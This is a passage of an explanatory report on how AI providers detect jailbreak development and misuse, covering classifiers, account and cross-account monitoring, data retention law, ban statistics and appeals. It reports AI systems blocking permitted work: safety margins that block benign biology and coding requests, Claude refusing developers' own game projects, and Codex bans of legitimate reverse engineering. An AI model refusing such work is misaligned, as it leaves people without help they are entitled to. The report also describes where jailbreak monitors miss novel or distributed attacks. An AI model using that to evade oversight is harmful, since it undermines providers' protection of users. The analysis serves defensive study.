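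OpenAI's version handles a dishonest customer somewhat better, because OpenAI receives each alert's category and severity and can use them to decide on enforcement. Only the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI's staff cannot check it against the text unless the customer chooses to share that text. A university laboratory that tested jailbreaks under this arrangement might have to hand over confidential transcripts to show that its work was legitimate.

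Anthropic also gives up some of the knowledge it cited to defend the 30-day rule. Under the new system its staff cannot review the conversations, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use them to train classifiers. If someone discovers a new jailbreak on an eligible customer's account, Anthropic may learn how it worked only if the customer explains it. An attack spread across several customers may be harder to recognize, particularly if Amazon runs the analysis for some and Anthropic for others.

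Help Net Security notes that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, and that Anthropic has not disclosed how long the rolling window is. A short window helps attackers, as the 60-answer example shows. Disclosing its length would help customers judge the protection, but it would also help attackers plan.

Small research groups may not get access. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, completing the application form does not guarantee it. A customer also needs cloud storage, money to pay for it and people who can investigate alerts. A bank already has all three, but a doctoral student would probably have to persuade her university to apply. The people whose legitimate work most resembles attack development may therefore have to leave their transcripts with the provider.

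### Other ways to monitor with less exposure

A provider can discard the text and keep only its classifiers' results. It might record that an account made 40 requests on Tuesday that looked like attempts to develop ransomware. This would catch a clumsy best-of-N attack and would reveal relatively little about a customer who asked about her divorce. It would miss a plan split into requests that each looked innocent, because the classifiers would flag none of them. The provider also couldn't recheck old requests with an improved classifier, and a human reviewer couldn't discover that the 40 requests came from a novelist.

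A provider can store a fingerprint of each prompt instead of its wording. A fingerprint is a short code, and similar texts usually get similar codes, so the provider can still find hundreds of near-identical prompts. An attacker can evade simple fingerprints by translating or thoroughly rewriting a prompt. More elaborate fingerprints that capture meaning are harder to evade, but they also reveal more about what the person wrote.

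Aggregate analysis hides individual conversations from the analyst. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group. The system drops groups with too few people. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although many of their conversations looked unremarkable on their own.

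Clio is suited to detecting misuse by many accounts at once. It is much less useful against a lone attacker with an unusual technique, because the rule that protects a lone patient with an unusual illness also hides the attacker. To ban the spammers, Anthropic also had to trace the group back to its accounts. So although Clio limits what analysts see at first, the company still needs stored conversations and some way to trace them.

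A provider could use these methods in stages, keeping counts and fingerprints for everyone and storing text only after an account's count had risen. It would not have the text from the start of an attack, possibly including the attempt that worked, but it would never store most customers' conversations for monitoring. The main gap would still be the divided plan, which might never raise the count.

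### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is a poor basis for monitoring, because an attacker could refuse or withdraw it. A provider is more likely to rely on its "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which involves a three-part test of purpose, necessity and balancing.

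A provider must have a lawful and specific purpose for processing user data. The regulation's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, accept fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, and a search for people developing jailbreaks resembles both. "Improving our services" is a different purpose, which a provider would have to justify separately.

To establish necessity, the provider has to show that it could not reasonably achieve its purpose as effectively in a less intrusive way. The weakness of single-request checks supports its case. But the newer systems make that case harder to defend, because a regulator could ask why employees need access to an individual's chats if software alone is good enough for a bank's. The provider could answer that the bank has its own reviewers and the individual does not, so someone at the provider has to correct the software's mistakes.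 It would still have to justify how long it keeps the data, since the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

The balancing test weighs the provider's interest against the user's rights and reasonable expectations. A user who has read the terms might expect an automated check, but probably not that an employee would read what he wrote about his depression. Automated analysis followed by quick deletion would therefore have a fairly good chance of passing, while routine human reading of unflagged chats would probably fail. Keeping flagged sessions for two years is harder to judge, but it becomes less defensible as more of the flagged accounts turn out to belong to innocent people.

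Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to data about health, religion, sexuality and political opinions, and a legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rule applies to the whole set. Chat logs are likely to be mixed in this way. Providers would then need an Article 9 exception, and none obviously fits a general search for misuse. This may be the weakest part of their legal position in Europe.

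With business customers, the provider usually acts as a "processor", which handles data on the customer's instructions. If it searches the data for its own purposes, it may become a "controller" and need its own legal basis. The GDPR protects information about people rather than trade secrets, and it does not ban 30 days of storage as such. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements is therefore too sweeping.

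### What US law requires

The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes it illegal to break into stored messages, but it exempts access that the provider authorizes. An email company can therefore read messages on its own servers without violating that provision, and an AI company probably can as well. The act is stricter about disclosure. A provider that serves the public generally may not give the contents to others, except with consent, to protect its own rights or property, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

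The federal Wiretap Act covers messages in transit. It allows interception by a party to the communication or with one party's consent, and AI companies could argue that both exceptions apply to them. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent for certain communications. How far these older laws apply to chatbots is unsettled, since the user is writing to the company's own model and not to another person.

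Americans therefore depend heavily on companies' promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, for example by storing data it has promised to delete. California requires large businesses to disclose how long they intend to keep personal information, or how they decide. It also forbids them to keep the information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed.

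### The objection from privacy and the providers' reply

A person could object to a provider storing millions of conversations even while accepting that its current employees are careful and its current purpose is good. Other people will want those conversations, and the users who wrote them, nearly all of whom are innocent, will have little say in who gets them.

Companies can find new uses for the conversations people already share with them, as Anthropic did in 2025. It had not trained its models on consumer chats by default, but that August it began asking users whether they would allow it, and it set a five-year storage period for those who agreed.

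The businesses that objected to the 30-day rule had the bargaining power to change it. Wells Fargo, for example, got storage in its own environment under its own encryption keys. An individual who tells a chatbot about an abortion or a plan to leave a violent husband has no comparable option, although exposure could harm her much more.

Providers reply that they have separated monitoring from other uses of the data. Anthropic writes that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will, and it cites its access logs and automatic deletion as further protection. But a provider that deletes all data immediately may leave a hospital exposed to ransomware that it could have helped prevent, which would put the privacy of the hospital's patients at risk.

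This is a good answer to the claim that monitoring is a pretext for collecting data. It is less reassuring about who can read the logs, because most users cannot inspect them and have to trust the company's account. A company also cannot promise to resist every legal demand. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and covered chats that users had deleted, but not the traffic of API customers with zero data retention.

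## How suspicious activity is detected, and how often detection is wrong

A monitor scores something it can observe, such as a prompt or a month of activity on an account, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Monitors flag some innocent people and miss some attacks. The false positive rate is the share of innocent prompts or accounts that a monitor flags, and the detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates, so a high detection rate is impressive only if the false positive rate is low.

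### Checking single prompts

When the doctoral student asks for ransomware, a classifier uses her prompt, and often the model's answer, to score how likely the exchange is to break the rules. If the score is too high, the provider can refuse the request, send it to a weaker model or have it checked more closely.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts with a probe, a small program that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. A probe takes almost no compute to run, so Anthropic can apply it to all traffic and set a low threshold for flagging an exchange. Flagged exchanges go to a larger classifier, and its output is used together with the probe's to decide whether to refuse. The system judges each answer together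 with its prompt because some answers look harmless without the question.

Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the system, and none found a jailbreak that made the protected model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor. Because almost all traffic is innocent, the false positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05 percent, or one exchange in 2,000. Even at that low rate, a service that handled 100 million exchanges a day would flag about 50,000 of them.

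Cybersecurity is harder for classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, notes that harmful prompts closely resemble common requests from people who defend computer systems. Google's researchers also found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones.

### Keeping up with new jailbreaks

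A classifier learns from past jailbreaks, but people keep inventing new ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 innocent ones dated between February and December 2023. The innocent prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. For a detector trained only on the first month's data, the share of jailbreaks missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent over nine months.

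The researchers then tried retraining the detector every week. People labeled only the first month of prompts. After that, each week's detector labeled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 percent to 0.3 percent. Detectors trained on human labels every week did no better. But when people had labeled only the first week of prompts, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate as low as 0.1 percent.

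The test was also fairly easy for the detector. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts were samples from 76 published jailbreaks, which Piet and colleagues combined with different harmful requests, so a detector would often be tested on a jailbreak it had already seen. They left out conversations of several turns, jailbreaks made for a single request, and attackers who adapt to the detector. Developing an attack is more like these omitted cases, because the attacker keeps changing the wording until something works. When the researchers tried two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the training data, the retrained detector caught only 10 percent and 14 percent of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

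For unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues propose active monitoring. When a prompt has drawn a harmful answer, a model separates the jailbreak from the request inside it, and the system tries the same jailbreak with ten other forbidden requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system counts the prompt as a jailbreak. This caught 51 percent and 79 percent of the successful prompts from the two unfamiliar kinds of attack. Its false positive rate on the main collection was 1 percent, ten times the rate the researchers used when testing weekly retraining. Active monitoring also does not detect failed attempts, which make up most of an attacker's prompts during development.

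Later research gives less reason to expect low error rates. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, using four small open-weight models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of the innocent prompts in a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, one detector flagged between 12 and 27 percent, depending on the model. A provider that tunes its monitor on curated examples may therefore flag several times as many innocent prompts as it expects.

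Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, aiming for 1 percent false positives. None of the four detectors caught more than 42 percent of jailbreaks on average across the twelve families. Piet and colleagues had reported 99.7 percent for an earlier detector, with a stricter limit on false positives. The detectors differ, but much of the gap is probably because the earlier one was tested mostly on jailbreaks like those it had trained on. Small changes in the threshold also had large effects. One detector caught 11 percent of one attack family at a false positive rate of 5.4 percent, and all of it at 7.6 percent.

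Other researchers look for signs that a new kind of attack has arrived. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the last ten prompts in a stream of attacks with every known attack method. It raises an alarm if no known method explains the latest ten for three steps in a row. The system detected 46 percent of unfamiliar methods, while a version that used the stream's whole history detected 65 percent. The system in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitors classifiers' scores for changes. It detected the arrival of jailbreaks in 17 of 20 test settings, but was unreliable on a small collection of 22 attacks. Such alarms can warn a provider that its classifier needs new training data, but they do not identify the person responsible for the attacks.

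### Judging one account over time

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure OpenAI Service, has documented how it monitors accounts. Its classifiers label harmful content in prompts and answers by category and severity. A second system uses those labels to score the customer's pattern of use. The score rises with the frequency and severity of the harmful content, and also reflects trends, urgency and signs that the behavior is intentional, such as "recurring jailbreak attempts".

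A high score leads to a review. By default, an AI model may examine a sample of the flagged prompts and answers, and an authorized employee may take over if the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable. Once the review confirms that the customer has passed a threshold of abusive behavior, Microsoft notifies the customer by email and may take further action. Some customers with confidential data can have human review turned off, but Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate.

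The documentation describes what goes into the score, but not how much each factor counts, where the threshold lies or how often the result is wrong. An outsider therefore cannot calculate how many jailbreak attempts would bring a customer under review. The student would probably score high on most of the factors, because she sends many severe requests and plainly means to get past the safeguards. Her repeated attempts are good evidence that she intends to break the safeguard, but they do not distinguish her from the criminal, who intends the same.

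Counting flags over time removes many chance errors. In a hypothetical example, a provider reviews any account that collects five flags in a month. An ordinary user sends 1,000 prompts that month, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05 percent of them at random. The number of flags approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with an average of half a flag. The user's chance of reaching five flags is about one in 5,800.

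The risk is much higher for a security engineer whose daily work resembles an attack. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of her 1,000 prompts a month, she averages 20 flags and will almost certainly be reviewed. Account-level monitoring therefore clears most people who were flagged by chance, but repeatedly flags people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. A provider could measure and publish false positive rates separately for groups such as security engineers and biologists.

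Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page explains that the company learns of suspicious activity from its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as well as its detection tools, and that investigators then review the activity. A tip from another company can help investigators find an attacker whose prompts never scored very high on the detection tools.

### Looking for accounts that act together

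Cross-account monitoring can find patterns too faint to notice on any one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes them to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it accuses of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba in a later campaign, between May and July 2026.

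One of the repeated prompts asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is an ordinary request. It became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and technical data about requests, and in DeepSeek's case it found shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A monitor at this level can therefore use both what the accounts ask and how they connect and pay. It scores how strongly the accounts appear to be linked and lists those that may belong together.

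*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied what a provider can do with only the queries. Khilar developed a monitor on about a million messages from WildChat, treating each internet address as an account, and then tested it once on messages from 17 later weeks. For the test, Khilar placed 50 simulated accounts, which worked together to copy a model's skills, among groups of real users' accounts.

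The monitor summarizes the topics each account asks about and compares them with traffic from the previous four weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same direction, and scores how concentrated the group's questions are. Khilar used past weeks without a simulated campaign to set a threshold that the most unusual group of ordinary users should exceed in only about 1 percent of weeks. When the score passes this threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and produces a short list of accounts for review.

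Different versions of the monitor raised an alarm in 86 to 100 percent of weeks for campaigns that made no effort to hide. They also raised false alarms in about 2 percent of weeks, twice the intended rate. During development, monitors that judged accounts one at a time had caught essentially none of these campaigns. In the development data, at least 94 percent of the accounts on one version's list belonged to the campaign, which would give an investigator a good place to start, but the list contained only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts.

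These results come from small populations in which colluding accounts were unrealistically common, at 14 to 50 percent of the accounts observed. When their share was 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that reliably caught campaigns while keeping false alarms near the intended rate. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would be only 0.05 percent. Khilar concludes that query monitoring works much better alongside other evidence. If a provider already knew 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, for instance from payment records, the same comparison of topics could find nearly all the others, though Khilar chose favorable thresholds for that test.

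Honest groups also set off the monitor. Khilar simulated customers who tested a model on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and divided the questions among 3 or 10 accounts. The monitor raised an alarm in 79 to 80 percent of weeks, about as often as it did for a campaign to copy the model. When the customers used MMLU, a benchmark that covers dozens of subjects, that fell to 2 to 7 percent. The monitor was responding to coordinated interest in a narrow topic, whatever the reason for it. Khilar therefore advises providers to treat an alarm as a reason for human review.

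### What carries over from copying to jailbreaking

Khilar's detection rates are a poor guide to how well a provider could find a group developing a jailbreak. Khilar's monitor depends on volume, and a company that copies a model needs thousands of answers on its chosen subjects. A group looking for a jailbreak may send far fewer prompts, but they contain forbidden requests, which are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic than mathematics problems. A provider could therefore start with prompts that a classifier had already flagged. That might work better, but the experiments did not test it.

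The disadvantage of hiding may not carry over to jailbreak development either. In Khilar's small training experiment, campaigns that escaped every detector gained at most 42 percent as much skill from the model as one that the monitor could detect. A company that hides its attempt to copy a model may therefore lose much of the skill it wanted to gain. Somebody developing a jailbreak can succeed by finding one method that works, so getting fewer answers might hinder him much less.

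The false alarms are more likely to carry over, because safety researchers also use standard lists of questions. AdvBench, which Tehabsim and colleagues used in their tests, contains 520 harmful requests. If the five-member university laboratory divided AdvBench among its accounts, its activity would look much like that of five criminals testing a jailbreak with the list.

### When innocent groups look the same

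Khilar gives a mathematical limit for the case in which innocent and guilty groups send indistinguishable queries. Suppose that in any given week there is a probability π that an innocent group appears whose queries follow exactly the same pattern as the attackers'. Suppose also that the provider tolerates an alarm in at most a share α of the weeks without an attack. A test that sees only queries must then satisfy:

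detection rate ≤ α / π

If the detection rate is *d*, the test also raises an alarm with probability *d* when the innocent group appears, because it cannot distinguish the two groups. Innocent groups alone therefore cause false alarms in a share π × *d* of weeks. That share cannot exceed α, so *d* cannot exceed α/π.

If the provider accepts false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, and an innocent group that looks identical to the attackers appears in 10 percent of weeks, the provider can detect at most 10 percent of attacks. If such a group appears in half of all weeks, the limit falls to 2 percent. On a large service, some research group may well be testing jailbreaks every week. The limit would then be 1 percent, which the provider could match by raising alarms at random in 1 percent of weeks.

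Real groups are seldom exactly alike, so a better monitor may find some difference between them. The provider can also accept more false alarms, which raises α, but the extra alarms will fall on innocent groups. The limit applies only to tests that rely on queries alone. A provider that also knows which accounts belong to a university laboratory can use this knowledge to tell the laboratory from the criminals.

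### Why most flags fall on people who are not attackers

Even when attackers behave differently from nearly everyone else, they may be so rare that most flagged accounts belong to other people. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to attackers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers and 1,000 to good-faith researchers who test jailbreaks. The base rate is then one in 100,000. A monitor flags 90 percent of the attackers, 90 percent of the researchers (because they do the same things), and 0.1 percent of everyone else.

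The monitor flags about 11,000 accounts, of which 90 belong to attackers. An employee who opened one at random would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding an attacker. Suppose engineers improved those odds by cutting the share of non-attackers who are flagged from one in a thousand to one in a million.

| Group | Accounts | Flagged at one in a thousand | Flagged at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
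| Attackers | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Everyone else | 9,998,900 | 9,999 | 10 |
| All flagged accounts | | 10,989 | 1,000 |
| Attackers' share of flagged accounts | | 0.8% | 9% |

The improvement is enormous for ordinary users, since nearly 10,000 of them no longer come under suspicion. It does nothing for the researchers, who now make up 90 percent of the flagged accounts. If *A* is the number of attackers, *R* the number of researchers and *N* the number of other accounts, and if *d* is the shared detection rate and *f* the false positive rate among the others, then:

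attackers' share of flags = dA / (dA + dR + fN)

If the monitor flags no one other than attackers and researchers, *f* is zero and *d* cancels out. Attackers' share of those flagged is then A / (A + R), which is 100 out of 1,100, or about 9 percent. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent would not change that share. Better accuracy of this kind cannot separate researchers from attackers, because the monitor already correctly identifies what both groups are doing.

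A provider could also overlook the problem if it watched only its overall false positive rate. In the last column, the monitor wrongly flags only 910 of 9,999,900 innocent accounts, or about one in 11,000, even though it flags nine out of every ten researchers. To find the problem, the provider would have to measure the false positive rate for researchers separately.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of attackers to researchers. If the numbers were reversed, with 1,000 attackers and 100 researchers, about 90 percent of the flags in the last column would fall on attackers, and a flag would be strong evidence. The monitor would still flag 90 of the 100 researchers. A provider might estimate the real ratio by investigating a random sample of flagged accounts, though some users' purposes would remain unclear.

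A monitor that looked for later steps in an attack would flag fewer researchers, but the provider would lose much of the advantage of catching attackers early.

Providers can instead look at information beyond the prompts. Anthropic writes in its explanation of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards that legitimate and harmful versions of high-risk work differ in their context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

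### Choosing the threshold

A provider still has to choose how much suspicion is enough. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a request is harmful, that missing a harmful request costs *M*, and that acting against an innocent one costs *F*. Acting is worthwhile if the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a mistake, so that p × M > (1 − p) × F. This gives the threshold:

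p > F / (F + M)

If allowing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. Most requests it blocked near that threshold would be harmless. Nobody can measure precisely how bad each error is, but the formula shows why a provider that fears a very serious attack might knowingly block harmless requests.

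According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely benign. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. The margin also limits the damage from weaker jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may get answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway, while the dangerous ones remain blocked.

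Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work with both legitimate and criminal uses, such as penetration testing and red teaming. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, because some harmful requests might otherwise get through. It intends to allow ordinary debugging, but accepts that this caution will block some of it.

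The margin grew again in June 2026, when Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a technique that Amazon researchers had found for getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags more benign requests during routine coding. Programmers therefore have more harmless requests flagged to prevent something that Anthropic did not consider very dangerous, since it judged the technique to be a borderline case involving only routine defensive work.

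Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it could not yet separate harmless questions from dangerous ones well enough. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, cutting the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. A person asking about a blood test is now more likely to get an answer from Fable 5, but Anthropic still blocks professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The improvement came largely from a classifier that could make finer distinctions, which is better than moving the blocking threshold and missing more dangerous requests.

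A wide margin is easier to defend when a wrongly flagged user only gets an answer from a weaker model. Losing an account harms an innocent user much more, so the formula gives a higher threshold for a ban. If missing an attacker were four times as harmful as banning an innocent user, the provider should ban a user only when the chance that they are an attacker is above 20 percent. A flag from the more accurate monitor in the table would not be enough, because only 9 percent of the accounts it flags belong to attackers. If the attacker were developing a weapon that could kill thousands, missing them might be so harmful that 9 percent would be more than enough.

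A provider therefore needs to distinguish between blocking a request and having evidence against the account that sent it. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to the Fable models, and the safety margin may cause a biologist or security engineer to have harmless requests blocked many times a week. If those blocks counted in full toward the account's score, the provider would treat requests it believed to be harmless as signs of an attack. Anthropic acknowledges in its usage policy that a block is not in itself a sign of a violation, but its announcements about the safety margin don't make clear how much repeated blocks count toward the score.

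## What happens after an account is flagged

Once a provider decides to respond to a flag, its options range from quietly watching the account to calling the police. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| Silent observation | Nothing at first, but the provider may learn his methods and find his other accounts | Strangers may read her chats, and she cannot object because she does not know |
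| Refusal | One failed attempt, which also teaches him something | A task she has to do another way |
| Switch to a weaker model | Less capable help | A worse answer |
| Request for identity | A borrowed or stolen identity, and a greater risk of being traced | Some privacy, or her access if she has no accepted document |
| Warning | Very little, and he learns to slow down or move | Time spent working out what she did wrong |
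| Suspension | A delay, or the price of another account | Interrupted work |
| Ban, including related accounts | Every account the provider can link to him | Her chats and subscription, and perhaps her colleagues' access |
| Report to authorities | An investigation and possibly prison | A police visit, legal costs and possibly arrest |

Bans can hurt honest users more than attackers. Attackers who expect bans keep nothing of value in their accounts, while an honest user may lose years of notes. Identity checks and account linking make bans harder to evade, but they also prevent a wrongly banned user from opening another account.

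Providers can also start with a mild response and escalate. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026), OpenAI may first warn or temporarily suspend even users who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material, and permanently remove their accounts after repeated violations.

### OpenAI's process for API customers

OpenAI has published a procedure for businesses that build products on its models. OpenAI sorts their requests into risk thresholds. If an organization repeatedly reaches high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organization loses access to the model. OpenAI introduced these checks with GPT-5, and its developer documentation still describes them in terms of that model, although the code examples now use a GPT-6 model.

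The week gives an honest company time to find the user responsible, but it might also give an attacker time to finish. The attack in the earlier example took 600 flagged attempts, which an attacker making 100 a day would complete in six days. He could not count on having all six days, however, because the errors would interrupt his work and OpenAI may also block an account for suspicious activity.

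OpenAI recommends that its customers attach a safety identifier to each request. This code stands for one end user without revealing a name, so OpenAI can avoid punishing a whole company for one person. If OpenAI suspects a user, it may hold back the answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user has violated its policies, it blocks that identifier completely. Anthropic and Meta can use such codes too, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a guide for companies that reach several providers' models through Vercel's service.

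A mistaken block is hard to correct because OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". An innocent user would depend on the company that runs the app to give them a new identifier, even though OpenAI asks such companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

OpenAI currently applies these identifier blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so the doctoral student's ransomware prompts would probably not trigger one. They could still count against her under OpenAI's general usage policies, where it warns that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access.

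A warning also helps less if the customer cannot find out what caused it. In a February 2025 support email that the customer uploaded, OpenAI restored an organization's access but wrote that it could not "provide specific details about the requests that triggered the warning". It offered a list of possible causes instead, so the customer still had to guess what to change.

### Appeals at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

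Anthropic also warns users before some bans. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on the amount of violating behavior across the entire account, so if five researchers share one account, each person's test prompts count against the other four. Anthropic may ban users for repeatedly violating its usage policy, otherwise breaching its terms, or signing up from an unsupported location.

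A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, and a member of a paused organization can request a review. Banned users can also export their data, although Anthropic may restrict what they get depending on the violation. That could matter a great deal to the student, because her transcripts are her results. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than usual and gives no deadline.

Google also hears appeals, but its penalties can extend to a person's entire Google account, so someone could lose access to years of email over a dispute about prompts.

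OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context and that the company reviews appeals. When OpenAI finds an offense that deserves a ban, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The post is mainly about violence, so OpenAI may handle other flags differently.

Some users describe a much less careful process. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波* (2026), reported that a subscriber to ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan lost an account on November 7 over a supposed link to another account OpenAI had closed. The subscriber denied ever having another account and said OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. A second subscriber, who belonged to one of OpenAI's cybersecurity access programs, reported losing an account without warning or email. According to VPNLab's *ChatGPT deactivates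 accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), several people said OpenAI rejected their appeals within minutes.

All of this comes from the users themselves, and someone OpenAI had banned for good reason might say the same. A quick rejection also does not prove that nobody reviewed the case, since a reviewer could confirm an obvious one in minutes. But someone wrongly linked to a stranger's account would find it very hard to disprove the link, particularly without knowing whether it was based on a payment card, an internet address or similar prompts.

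### What the ban figures reveal

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses. The figures below for 2024 come from its *Platform Security* (2025), and those for the first half of 2026 come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). For the second half of 2025, the number of bans comes from an earlier edition of *System Trust and Reporting*, and the appeals figures come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, an article on the developer site DEV that repeats Anthropic's figures.

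| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the most recent period, Anthropic reversed about 0.4 percent of its bans. The share of bans that were mistaken could be much higher, because there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Many of the accounts that were not appealed presumably belonged to spammers and fake customers who had no case to make, but some may have belonged to innocent people who gave up or never learned that they could appeal.

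Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods in the table, while reversals rose about 25-fold. A larger share of the bans may have been mistaken, or Anthropic's reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The totals also combine people who broke the usage policy with people who signed up from an unsupported country, so they are almost no help in estimating how often Anthropic bans people for testing jailbreaks or how often those bans are mistaken.

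### The reverse-engineering bans

A dispute over home electronics in October and November 2026 showed how easily a provider can mistake legitimate technical work for an attack. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished program or device works, often by decompiling its machine code into a form people can read. The tool Reverse Engineer Anything made this easy with coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026), a 404 Media report, describes people who used the tool to revive gadgets that manufacturers had abandoned and to put new operating systems on their televisions. Criminals also decompile programs to look for weaknesses they can exploit.

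The first reports of bans appeared on October 12, according to VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). A Chinese-speaking user said that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried to use the tool with Codex. On October 23, a user called log4j, who had been working on Samsung televisions, reported being banned for "cyber abuse". The user estimated the loss at about $500 and said they had used the account only for local reverse engineering, never to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

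On October 26 Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied to the complaints on X. He wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. A week later another developer reported a cyber-abuse warning after using Codex to review the security of their own code. If the developer's report is accurate, either OpenAI had not yet released the fix or it did not cover this kind of work.

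Claude users complained about refusals, but VPNLab found no reports that Anthropic had banned anyone over the refused requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that game developers said Claude had refused to work on their own projects. Users linked these refusals to an alleged instruction not to recreate specific existing games, so some may have had more to do with copying than with hacking.

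Koebler sees the restrictions as large AI companies protecting large manufacturers from their own customers. The alleged rule about games gives this view some support for Claude, but it explains the Codex bans less well. OpenAI labeled those bans cyber abuse, and one of its engineers publicly called most of the blocks a mistake. Matt Brown, a security researcher who uses AI to analyze devices, told 404 Media that every block on reverse engineering he had seen fell into the cyber category. He thinks the companies are under pressure not to help criminals and have set their filters strictly. He is now buying hardware to run open-weight models himself.

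The bans and warnings are known only from users' posts. Gogineni confirmed that OpenAI was blocking people by mistake, but not that any particular user was innocent, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many accounts it restricted or whether it will restore them. The episode also exposes a weakness in the appeals process. People with a good case learned from an engineer's social media post, after a public outcry, that OpenAI had probably misjudged them, and someone banned for a less popular activity might never have found out.

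### How much to explain

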